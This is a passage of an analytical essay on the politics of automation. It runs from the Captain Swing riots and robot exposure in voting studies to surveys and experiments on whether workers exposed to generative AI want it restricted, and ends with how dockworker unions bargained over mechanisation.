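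Labourers rioted less when they could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, where poor families had kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

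The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots may still have delayed mechanisation. A 2017 version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the 2020 article omits this result. The riots also helped bring about the political reform of 1832, when Parliament extended the vote to more people, though not to farm labourers.

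### Changing party

By the late twentieth century, the people who lost work to machines could vote. Industrial robots mostly replaced men without degrees. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each extra robot in a local American labour market reduced employment there by about six workers. Office software replaced bookkeepers, secretaries and telephone operators, many of them women with a mid-level education. Neither group formed a movement like the Luddites.

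Frey and colleagues asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They had no count of robots in each town, so they estimated each area's exposure from its industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs in 2011 × national rise in robots per 1,000 workers, 2011–15)

If a fifth of an area's jobs were in car plants, an industry that added ten robots per 1,000 workers, and the rest were in industries that added none, the area's exposure would be 0.2 × 10, or 2. The researchers compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties, controlling for education, race, age, unemployment, Chinese imports and other influences. A recent local shock could have changed both a county's industries and its politics, so they also recalculated exposure using employment patterns from 1980.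 In their preferred estimate, each unit of exposure added 1.309 percentage points to Trump's share, so the hypothetical area would have shifted towards him by 2.6 points more than an area without new robots. Among real counties, the difference between one a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three-quarters of the way up was smaller, at about 0.9 points.

Frey and colleagues then calculated that if exposure to robots had grown by 95 per cent less, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have become president. This is the study's best-known result and its weakest. Trump won those three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so almost any influence worth a percentage point could have decided the election, and in the recalculation Clinton carries Pennsylvania by only one hundredth of a point. The estimate also falls from 1.309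 to 0.545 with the 2011 employment patterns and the same controls. With the lower estimate, Clinton would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won. Robots probably helped him, but whether they changed the outcome depends on which estimate is right.

County figures also cannot show whether the people who changed their vote were laid-off welders, their relatives or shopkeepers who had lost customers. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in Western Europe instead. A person's current job is a poor guide to whether robots have hurt them, because someone who would once have worked in a car plant may now be unemployed or delivering food. They therefore used age, sex, education and region to estimate which occupations each person would probably have entered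 before robots spread. They combined this with a score for how easily machines could do the work of each occupation and with the pace of robot adoption in the person's country in a given year.

People at the 75th percentile of this exposure measure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th percentile, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. This is a large difference, because average support for the radical right was then around 5 per cent, although most highly exposed people still did not vote for it. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and worries about status. The data end in 2016, and radical-right parties have since grown a great deal. Austria's Freedom Party won 28.85 per cent in 2024 and Alternative for Germany won 20.8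 per cent in 2025, according to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*. The estimates do not cover this growth, so they do not show how much of it automation caused.

More than 70 per cent of the robots in the standard data are in car making, and Gallego and Kurer advise reading the research on robots as a set of case studies of that industry.

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier paper covering 14 countries, found that robot exposure did not help left-wing parties and may have hurt the mainstream ones. That is odd, since other surveys show that workers at risk of automation want more redistribution and more help for declining industries, which are left-wing policies. The researchers suggest that promises of compensation had lost credibility, because governments were short of money and the main parties of left and right had come to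 offer similar welfare policies. Unions, which used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, had also weakened. Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that the team suspected this was part of the reason and was collecting data to test it.

Radical-right parties offered protection in very general terms, including trade barriers and, in some cases, a tax on companies that adopt robots. Workers hurt by earlier automation helped to strengthen parties that later favoured AI adoption in the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied.

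### Keeping the job but losing status

Most people in routine jobs were never dismissed. These jobs still make up 25 to 30 per cent of employment in rich democracies, and their number shrinks mainly because employers do not replace workers who retire. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used this slow decline to separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of fearing its loss. He compared routine workers whose careers had diverged, using surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

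Workers who lost their jobs tended to respond with economic demands. Support for right-wing populists came instead from people who were still employed but thought that others were overtaking them. Kurer's explanation is that holding on in a shrinking occupation makes people anxious about their place in society, and so more receptive to socially conservative and nostalgic appeals. The two groups are hard to compare because workers who stay in an occupation differ in other ways from those who leave. Kurer used a statistical method designed for careers in which one move affects the next, but it cannot adjust for differences that the surveys did not record.

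Other research on Western Europe has similar findings. *Dualization and Electoral Realignment* attributes the rise of right-wing populist parties to manufacturing workers, traditionally the secure part of the labour force, who feared relative decline. Service workers had more unemployment and more insecure contracts, but they most commonly responded by abstaining. *Who Is Left Behind* finds that the economic force behind populist radical-right voting is a decline in people's income position relative to others.

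These findings make compensation look less promising as a political remedy. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, and the voters in Kurer's study still had one. He suggests that traditional welfare policy may do little to weaken right-wing populism. Rules that reserve work for an occupation would address a loss of standing more directly, because they would protect the occupation itself. But routine workers rarely campaigned for such rules against software or robots.

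### Why so few people asked for limits on machines

Limits on automation had broad public support. In a 2017 Pew survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 58 per cent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, and 85 per cent favoured restricting machines to hazardous jobs. But Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016 and did not pledge to halt it. He promised to bring back jobs in mines and factories, many of which machines had eliminated, and as president he raised tariffs.

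One reason workers did not object more to automation is that the machines replacing them were often at another company. French firms that bought robots hired more people, but competitors without robots cut more jobs than those firms added, according to a study that Gallego and Kurer review. People who worked alongside the robots therefore had reason to welcome them. Unlike the Luddites, who could break the frames that were taking their work, workers laid off by the competitors would have had to object to another company's investment.

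The timing of the job losses also hid their cause. Most of the fall in routine employment in the United States happened during recessions, when lay-offs were easy to blame on the economy, and the jobs did not return in the recovery. In one American study, six in ten workers displaced by robots left the labour force. The younger ones often went back to education, and the older ones retired early or claimed disability benefits, which made them hard to organise.

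In American regions and industries with strong unions, pay in routine occupations held up while the number of routine jobs fell faster than elsewhere. This suggests that unions protected the wages of existing members at the expense of future ones. American dockworkers, whose contracts restrict automation, are a well-known exception.

Nicole Wu, a political scientist, analyzed a large 2016 survey of American voters in *Misattributed Blame?* (2022). Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of those views. Wu concludes that people blame foreigners for damage that technology has done. Her evidence is a correlation, and some of these workers may have been hurt by trade too.

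Experiments support her reading. In work by Di Tella and Rodrik that Anelli and colleagues cite, people tended to prefer trade protection as the remedy for job losses even when told that technology was the cause. In another experiment, participants deciding whom a company should lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Automation seems to make people more hostile to human competitors, even when they know that it caused the job losses.

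Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) reports three survey experiments in which some American workers received information about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. The information persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade. If they had held those views simply because they didn't know machines were responsible for job losses, the information should have changed their preferences.

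Zhang's result is limited because a few paragraphs in a survey have little influence compared with years of campaigning about China and the Mexican border, and because opinions on trade and immigration are closely tied to party loyalty. Her main results concern such policies, so they don't show whether better-informed workers would support direct limits on machines. There is also some evidence that workers already blamed technology for job losses, though no politician had turned the complaint into a proposal. In a 2014 poll, 35 per cent of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 who were able to work gave technology as a reason they were out of work, slightly more than the 32 per cent who mentioned jobs moving overseas.

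*Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, found that digital technology was a marginal topic in British party manifestos. Labour gave it particularly little attention, and the Conservatives discussed it almost entirely as a source of prosperity and business opportunities. Parties saw little to gain from attacking digital technology, and the paper's main finding helps to explain why.

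### The ordinary winners

Most research on automation and politics looks at either people who lost out or the founders of technology companies. Gallego and colleagues looked at the whole British workforce between 1997 and 2017. They measured how much computer equipment, software and communications technology each industry owned per employee, and matched this to a yearly survey covering 61,071 people. They then followed people who stayed in the same industry and tested whether their pay and politics changed when that industry invested faster than others. Because this method compares each person only with themselves, fixed differences such as family background cannot explain the results.

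An extra £1,000 of digital technology per worker raised the take-home pay of university graduates by about 40 pence an hour, or £768 a year. It cut the pay of people with no qualifications by about 16 pence an hour. By 2015 some 61 per cent of the sample had enough education to gain, though those with only upper-secondary qualifications also faced a slightly higher risk of unemployment. Another fifth neither gained nor lost pay. People with little formal education, around 20 per cent of the sample, clearly lost out.

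The winners' politics also changed. The same £1,000 made graduates about 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the Conservatives, about 0.6 points more likely to vote, and about 1.5 points more likely to support whichever party was in government. These effects are small, and £1,000 is a large increase for most industries. But they applied to most workers and could build up over several years of investment.

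Most of the political effect appeared after May 2010, when the Conservatives led the government and a vote for them could both reward the incumbent and support lower taxes. Under Labour, digital investment did not significantly raise support for either party. One right-wing British government is limited evidence that winners generally move right, and the evidence that they favour whoever is in power also comes mainly from those years.

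The study probably understates the reaction of workers harmed by technology, since it follows people who remained in work. It found that workers with no qualifications became more likely to support the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party, but they made up only about 4 per cent of the sample and the estimate is very imprecise. Oddly, this group also became less favourable to state intervention in the economy, possibly because they feared competition for welfare benefits. If these estimates are right, the British workers whom technology hurt most were moving away from politics that might have regulated it.

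Digital technology produced three satisfied voters for every dissatisfied one, and the satisfied voters were also more likely to turn out. A party that proposed limits on office software would have threatened the pay rises of its best-educated supporters to help people who were asking for something else.

### What may be different for office workers

Generative AI could harm many of the people who usually gain from new technology. Education protected people against office software, but occupations that require a degree are now among the most exposed to AI. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* starts from the same contrast, that robots mainly affected the middle-skilled working class while AI may replace cognitive tasks. If graduates' pay stagnates, governments will lose some of the support that earlier technology gave them. This would happen even if no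 voter mentioned AI, because people judge incumbents partly by how their own lives are going.

So far, job losses from AI look much like those of the robot era, because they have mainly affected young people whom firms did not hire. A graduate who never gets a job in an insurance office is like the man who would once have worked in a car plant. The method that Anelli and colleagues devised for robots therefore suits such graduates better than measures based on current occupation.

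Kurer's finding probably applies to accountants and junior lawyers too, since they care about their standing at least as much as machine operators do. An experienced accountant could keep her job and salary and still resent software that lets a beginner produce the same report. But she may not move in the same political direction as a machine operator. In Germany, downwardly mobile voters without a degree have tended towards the radical right, while those with a degree have tended towards the radical left. A wave of automation that affects graduates first could therefore strengthen parties that are friendlier to regulation than the ones that gained support from the spread of robots.

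Voters may also be less likely to blame the wrong cause when AI takes jobs. Few voters saw an industrial robot, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and can watch one do part of their own job. Some employers name AI when they announce lay-offs. Voters could still blame trade and immigration, since companies also send office work abroad and recruit skilled foreigners. Zhang's respondents accepted that machines threatened jobs but wanted the same policies as before, so blaming AI may not be enough to make voters demand limits on it. A later section describes experiments on generative AI that test this more directly.

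Caprettini and Voth's comparison of parishes near and far from factory towns suggests that workers' reactions to automation depend on what other work they can find. Farm labourers with no factory nearby rioted. American telephone operators and railway telegraphers lost their jobs in the twentieth century without much protest, at a time when growing industries offered most workers better-paid work. A displaced paralegal who can become a compliance officer is closer to the telephone operators. If AI takes over compliance work in the same year, she is closer to the farm labourers, though unlike them she can vote.

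## Do workers whose jobs are exposed to AI want it restricted?

Workers in exposed occupations do not all want the same thing from government. They worry somewhat more than other workers about losing their jobs, but some expect AI to raise their pay, and studies of how they vote have conflicting results. The best evidence that they would support restrictions comes from an experiment in which workers watched an AI do a central task of their job. In another experiment, people who used AI for help with general office tasks became less supportive of limiting AI.

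Almost all of this research covers people who already have jobs, so it mostly misses the young people firms did not hire, the group most clearly harmed so far.

### Fear ahead of displacement

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. From the second wave on, they asked respondents how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 per cent. It was 25 per cent among people who used AI at work and 18 per cent among those who did not. The figure for non-users comes from March 2026 alone, because only AI users were asked this question in earlier waves.

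The averages obscure how skewed the estimates were. About 53 per cent of non-users and 40 per cent of users thought the risk was below 5 per cent, while a tenth of users thought it was above 50 per cent.

Even so, 20 per cent is high compared with what workers usually expect. In a New York Fed survey that Hartley and colleagues cite, American workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 per cent. If that chance stayed the same in the second year, the two-year risk would be about 24 per cent, most of it from AI. The AI question may have inflated the answers, though, because it asked people to consider only that risk.

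The researchers then looked for the job losses that workers feared. They compared more and less exposed occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT, using online job postings up to February 2025 and the government's household survey up to November 2025. In occupations whose exposure predicted ten percentage points more AI use, job postings fell by an estimated 2.7 per cent relative to other occupations, and the share of workers moving into unemployment each month rose by an estimated 0.14 percentage points. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

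If AI took a fifth of all jobs over two years at a steady pace, nearly 1 per cent of workers would lose their jobs every month. That would almost double the usual monthly flow of about 1.1 per cent from work into unemployment. Hartley and colleagues found no increase on that scale.

Workers may still turn out to be right. Their forecasts from March 2026 can't be checked until March 2028. The tests also can't rule out moderate harm, since the monthly flow into unemployment could have risen by as much as 0.37 percentage points, a third of its usual level, without contradicting the data. A measure of lay-offs misses jobs that firms never fill. And when the researchers used Anthropic's exposure score, which is based largely on observed use, job postings fell by a statistically significant 11 per cent for every ten points of predicted AI use. They distrust this estimate because firms that are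 already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, in which case heavy use would be a result of falling demand for workers.

Workers in more exposed occupations are only modestly more fearful. They put their risk at 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent among workers in less exposed ones. The gap is wider in *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs's survey of 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. These raw percentages pool all four countries, and the Indian sample was both unusually worried about automation and 84 per cent white-collar, so some of the gap may reflect differences between India and the other three countries.

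People also worry more about the labour market in general than about their own jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. They first reported this in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Someone who fears for her own job has a reason to want AI kept out of her occupation, while someone who fears for the country may be just as content with unemployment insurance or retraining.

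### Expected winners and losers

In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of British workers how they expected AI to affect their own jobs, since exposure scores do not separate winners from losers. About 24 per cent expected to lose from it, 10 per cent expected to gain, and roughly two-thirds expected neither.

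These expectations correlated with experts' exposure scores, but the scores did not explain who expected to gain and who expected to lose. Education, sex, age and sector of employment also mattered.

People who expected to gain from AI and people who expected to lose from it supported redistribution to a similar degree, but they differed over immigration and over investment in education and training. Support for redistribution is therefore a poor sign that someone feels threatened by AI, and a union or party that offered only higher benefits would have trouble telling which of its supporters felt threatened.

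Losers outnumber winners in Green and colleagues' survey, but another European study, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect AI to make them more productive and so improve their earnings and job prospects. Both findings can hold if losers outnumber winners in the workforce as a whole but winners are concentrated in the most exposed occupations, many of which are well paid.

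Workers who expect a pay rise have less reason to pay taxes for a safety net. The Western European study, which combines survey data with an experiment, finds that exposed workers support redistribution less than others do. This suggests that exposure to AI makes voters more satisfied, much as office software did for British graduates, at least while they expect to gain from it.

### How exposed workers vote

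In that study, workers in exposed occupations were also less likely to support the left or the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* uses European Social Survey data from 26 countries and finds instead that exposed workers were more likely to support radical-right parties. Blaming migrants for economic harm and declining trust in politics accounted for much of the link.

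Timing could be one reason for the disagreement. The second study uses waves 8 to 10 of the survey, whose interviews ended before ChatGPT was released, so its respondents cannot have been reacting to generative AI, and few had seen any AI do office work. The study measures exposure by comparing the technology described in patents with the tasks of each occupation, so it may also capture older kinds of automation. The two studies also cover different countries, with the second's sample of 26 extending well beyond Western Europe.

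How a study treats education could also reverse the result. Exposed workers tend to be graduates, and graduates tend not to vote for the radical right. Suppose a town has 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates, with the invented voting figures below.

| Group | Exposed to AI | Not exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 80 people, 10% vote radical right | 20 people, 5% vote radical right |
| Non-graduates | 20 people, 30% vote radical right | 80 people, 25% vote radical right |
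| Whole town | 14% vote radical right | 21% vote radical right |

Exposed workers in this town are seven percentage points less likely than others to vote for the radical right, but five points more likely than others with the same education. The first figure accurately describes how exposed workers vote, but the second comes closer to the effect of exposure on their vote, provided that education is the only other difference that matters.

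The mediation analysis, which splits the link into the parts that run through migration attitudes and distrust, also assumes that exposure to AI leads workers to blame migrants. Each wave of the European Social Survey interviews different people, so the data cannot show whether workers began to blame migrants only after their jobs became exposed.

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares how US counties voted in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The researchers measured how many vacancies each county had per unemployed person and how much of that demand for workers came from AI jobs. Like the researchers who studied robots and Trump's vote, they combined each county's existing mix of occupations with a nationwide shock, in this case the release of ChatGPT.

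A county one standard deviation higher on this measure gave the Democrats about 3.4 percentage points more of the vote. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Antoniades and colleagues argue that moderate voters rewarded the party of the sitting president, Joe Biden, for a strong local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. The Democrats still lost the election, so the result is about differences between counties.

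This evidence comes from places where AI created work, so it is weak evidence about workers whose jobs AI threatens. It also doesn't show that AI favours the left in general. Like the British office workers who gained from digital technology, these voters may have rewarded whoever was in office. With a Republican in the White House since January 2025, the same habit would now help the Republicans, although an influx of graduates would still favour the Democrats.

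There is less evidence on people whose prospects have worsened. In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) argues that students see a good job as the reward for their effort, so they see a threat to graduate employment as a broken promise. He predicts that they will see society as less fair, support more redistribution and move left. Antoniades and colleagues cite his work as evidence that young people's preferences have, if anything, turned left in response to AI. If that holds up, the first large group to lose out from AI is moving towards parties that favour redistribution, while many older colleagues in the same occupations have reason to be content.

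### Using AI and watching it work

Surveys like these cannot separate the effect of AI from other differences between exposed and unexposed workers as easily as experiments can, because in an experiment researchers randomly choose who encounters the technology.

For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Everyone then answered questions about job risk, AI and social policy.

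People who used ChatGPT felt no more at risk of losing their jobs than those who did not, either to the technology or to a colleague who was better at using it. The researchers had predicted that using it would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI. Users were instead more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to support government limits on its use. But they also expressed more progressive views on social policy and placed themselves further to the left.

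Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who would not. Political scientists call this concern for society as a whole sociotropic. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers had not registered it in advance and did not test it separately. If they are right, hands-on experience with AI leads people towards compensation and away from restrictions.

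Another experiment appears to point the other way. *What If You See It?*, an unpublished 2025 study by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig, showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. Its summary of the study doesn't give the size or direction of the effect, but support probably rose, because the paper groups the study with others on threats to people's own jobs.

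An earlier experiment led by Gallego and published in 2022 had similar results. According to Haslberger and colleagues, reading about technological risks increased people's support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. In surveys about earlier automation, workers at risk wanted more redistribution, but many of them also had low pay and insecure contracts, which are reasons to want benefits regardless of technology. Experiments remove those differences, and in these two the remaining demand was for limits on the technology.

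The British users and the viewers of the videos may have reacted differently because they saw AI do different things. Editing an email or reading a difficult text is a side task in most jobs, and help with it saves time. Workers who watch a video of AI doing the task that defines their occupation see that it could replace them.

Hartley and colleagues' survey fits this explanation. They split Americans who used AI at work into two groups at the median level of fear. Among the more fearful users, 34 per cent used AI for writing, compared with 49 per cent of the less fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming (17 per cent against 13) and for designing technology (19 per cent against 13). They argue that people who use AI to draft text see it as an aid, while people who watch it write code see it doing work central to their job.

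The American survey also found that workers who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs, which seems to contradict the British experiment. Among people in the same broad occupational group and of similar age, sex, race and education, the perceived risk of job loss was 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of AI use a week. Workers may learn from long use that AI can replace them, which they would not have time to learn in a 28-minute survey. Or workers who fear for their jobs may practise more to keep up.

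The British participants used the ChatGPT of July 2023, which was far less capable than the models Americans were using at work in early 2026. Someone who saw a current model handle the same email might be less relaxed. The participants were also early adopters, and Haslberger and colleagues point out that such people may have felt ahead of their coworkers.

An experiment also cannot show that a shift in opinion will affect votes. Antoniades and colleagues warn that studies which ask people to imagine losing their jobs to AI may not carry over to real behaviour. This concern applies less to the video experiment, because workers watched a video instead of imagining a scenario. But the experiment still relied on what workers told researchers, and someone who supports AI regulation on a questionnaire may not care enough about it to choose a party on that basis.

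Arntz and colleagues gave a random group of Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation's likely effects on jobs. Concern fell on average, but the findings shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. An average effect close to zero, like the one Baobao Zhang found when she told Americans about automation, could therefore come from opposite effects that cancel out.

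### What compensation can't replace

Jacobs asked a different question, which is whether money could make up for the loss of a job at all. In his model, the yearly payment that would persuade a worker to leave voluntarily is

payment needed = salary + (non-monetary value of working − non-monetary value of not working) ÷ value of an extra unit of money

The non-monetary value of a job includes purpose, company and status. Suppose an archivist earns $50,000 a year, values the purpose and company of her work at $15,000, and values the life she would lead without it at $5,000. She would need $60,000 a year to leave willingly. A colleague with the same salary who cares only about pay, and who values free time at $10,000, would accept $40,000. If AI replaced both and the government paid each of them their full salary, the colleague would be better off and the archivist $10,000 worse off.

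Among the workers Jacobs classified, about 33 per cent valued the work for its own sake, 26 per cent mainly the pay and benefits, 23 per cent the company of others, and 17 per cent status. He then offered them a guaranteed income in place of their jobs, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent.

Around three-quarters would leave their jobs for their full salary or less, and slightly more than half for 80 per cent of it. So most people value free time more than whatever the job provides besides money. But 20 per cent refused even 120 per cent of their salary, as did nearly one in four of those who valued the work for its own sake. Status-driven workers would leave for the least money, perhaps because a guaranteed income would let them start a business or look for a more prestigious post.

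Compensation would therefore satisfy many exposed workers, but a substantial minority would not be satisfied, and they have the strongest reason to want a restriction that keeps their jobs. The survey probably overstates how many people a payment would satisfy, because accepting a generous offer to quit is more pleasant than losing a job to software. Also, no government has promised to pay displaced workers their full salary permanently.

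People who felt more threatened by AI asked for less money to leave their jobs. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, the payment they required fell by about 2 percentage points of salary among workers who cared mainly about pay, and by 3 to 4 points among those who cared about the work itself or the company. Threatened workers could be settling for less because they expect the job to be worth less soon. Jacobs notes that people who are gloomy about their jobs could also be more likely both to want to leave and to expect automation.

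Workers who felt more threatened by AI also had sharper political reactions. Workers who cared mainly about pay were the most pessimistic on average. In Britain, where the survey asked additional questions, they were also the furthest left on economic issues and the most willing to tear down existing institutions. But pessimism rose faster with perceived threat among people attached to their work for other reasons. The more harm these workers expected AI to do to jobs in their industry, the more likely they were to call the political system "rigged".

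Jacobs's explanation is that these workers stand to lose something that benefits cannot replace. A simpler possibility is that people who cared mainly about pay were already so pessimistic that they had less room to become more so. His evidence is correlational, and he does not claim that threat caused the reactions. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs holds a post, supported the survey.

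White-collar workers felt more threatened than manual workers, but the two groups were similarly attached to their jobs. About 38 per cent of professionals and 33 per cent of craft workers valued the work mainly for its own sake, and this hardly varied with income. White-collar workers were only slightly more likely to refuse the largest payment (21 per cent, against 17 per cent of manual workers). If robots reach electricians and machinists some years after AI reaches office workers, these results give no reason to expect that they will be more satisfied with cash than office workers are.

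Workers can also be angry at a system they see as rigged without wanting any particular rule. A worker who distrusts politicians may doubt that they would regulate AI in her interest, and may vote for a party that promises to remove them from power, whatever its policy on AI.

### From opinion to action

Support for action on AI is common, including among people whose jobs are less exposed. In a 2026 poll of working-class American voters, reported in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, even the least popular of several policies had 69 per cent support. That policy would tax large companies that replace workers with AI and put the money into an unemployment fund.

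Battiston and colleagues tested whether political messages could turn such opinions into action. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while a control group read nothing. Participants then gave their views on policy and could sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows the differences from the control group in percentage points.

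| Statement read | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves. The other two statements made them less willing. About 43 per cent of all participants agreed to sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent signed one on the website. The survey company did not allow the link until the final screen, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Even so, signing takes a minute, far less time than joining a campaign, and Olson's theory predicts that few people will do either for a benefit they would share with everyone.

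The statements also had little effect on which policies people preferred. The researchers counted support for stronger regulation of AI and social media together with support for breaking up large technology companies. This combined support rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so raising the subject seems to have been enough to increase it. A tax on robots was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups.

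Reading the statements did not make people think their own jobs were at greater risk. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were thinking more about society than about themselves, as Haslberger and colleagues concluded about their ChatGPT users. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that both motives probably shape workers' views on regulation. The video experiment suggests that self-interest becomes stronger when the threat is specific to someone's occupation, unlike the threat in a politician's speech about the whole economy.

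Battiston and colleagues cite research in which messages about protecting workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring or immigration. This preference for human opponents over machines also shaped the politics of robots.

In the sample as a whole, the statements moved people from the optimistic and pessimistic petitions towards the balanced one, but they were more polarising among people in highly exposed occupations. This would make sense if an exposed occupation includes both people who hope to gain from AI and people who expect to lose their jobs to it. If a union in such an occupation campaigned for limits on AI, some of its own members could sign a petition against those limits.

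## Which occupations have the means to obtain restrictions?

Workers who want limits on AI need a way to make an employer or legislature agree. American workers have won limits on automation by striking where a stoppage is very costly, by holding licences that legally reserve the work for qualified people, and by negotiating union contracts. Some also have influence inside companies or political parties. The occupations most exposed to language models mostly lack these means. Construction workers have several of them, but use them to defend the building of data centres.

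The table compares nine American occupations. The percentages for programmers and data entry clerks are Anthropic's figures for how much of each occupation's work AI use already covers, and the other exposure ratings are rough judgments. The union shares are approximate and describe broad occupational groups, except for the construction figure, which covers the whole industry in 2025.

| Occupation | Exposure to language models | Union or licence | Main means | What its unions or associations have asked for |
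|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers | Low, but automated cranes and vehicles threaten them | Union contracts at the main ports | Strikes | Limits on automated equipment |
| Truck drivers | Low, but driverless trucks threaten them | Driving licence; a minority in unions | Lobbying by the Teamsters union | A human operator in every driverless truck |
| Screenwriters and film actors | High for writers, mixed for actors | Union contracts with the main studios | Strikes and contracts | Consent, credit and pay when studios use AI |
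| Therapists | Medium | State licence | Licensing law | A ban on therapy by AI |
| Nurses | Low to medium | State licence; a minority in unions | Contracts | Bargaining over hospital AI; a pause on data centres |
| Teachers | Medium | State licence for public schools; about a third of education workers in unions | Party influence and contracts | Safeguards and training |
| Programmers | High (75%) | No licence; under 5% of computing workers in unions | Influence inside firms | No common demand |
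| Data entry clerks | High (67%) | No licence; about a tenth of office workers in unions | Very few | The office workers' union OPEIU opposes data centres |
| Electricians | Low | Often a state or local licence; 11% of construction workers in unions | Contracts and party influence | No halt to data centres; union labour on the sites |

### Strikes at a bottleneck

A strike is most powerful when customers can neither postpone the work nor get it done elsewhere. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 500 dockworkers who earn $400 a day go on strike, and the delays cost shipping lines and their customers $10 million a day. Each striker gives up $400 a day and causes $20,000 in losses. If 500 insurance clerks who earn $200 a day go on strike, most claims can wait, so the insurer might lose only $50,000 a day, or $100 per striker. This difference in losses lets dockworkers demand better terms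 than clerks can.

The union of West Coast dockworkers, the ILWU, had long enforced limits on the weight of each load and minimum sizes for work gangs. Its leaders concluded that they could not resist new machinery forever, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history. The union gave up many of these rules in its 1960 agreement with the port employers, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*. In exchange, longshoremen working at the time received higher wages, job security and better pensions. The industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, and employers paid about $29 million, roughly a seventh of that, into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

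This was compensation for removing restrictions, and it protected the men already on the docks. People who would have become longshoremen ten years later had no part in the bargain, like the young Germans whom factories stopped hiring after installing robots.

The agreement didn't end the conflict. In July 1971 about 15,000 ILWU members went on strike, mainly over the mechanisation of freight, and closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days. A court injunction interrupted the strike, and Congress passed emergency legislation that required arbitration. Dockworkers can impose enormous costs, but those costs also give the government a reason to intervene.

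The ILA, the union on the East and Gulf Coasts, kept more of its restrictions. Its 2018 contract had already ruled out fully automated terminals. In October 2024 its 45,000 longshoremen struck for three days, until employers agreed to raise pay by 62 per cent over six years. That deal depended on settling the automation dispute by 15 January, Fortune (2025) reported. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side in December. The two sides settled in January, and nearly 99 per cent of voting members supported the agreement, according to a later Fortune (2025) report.

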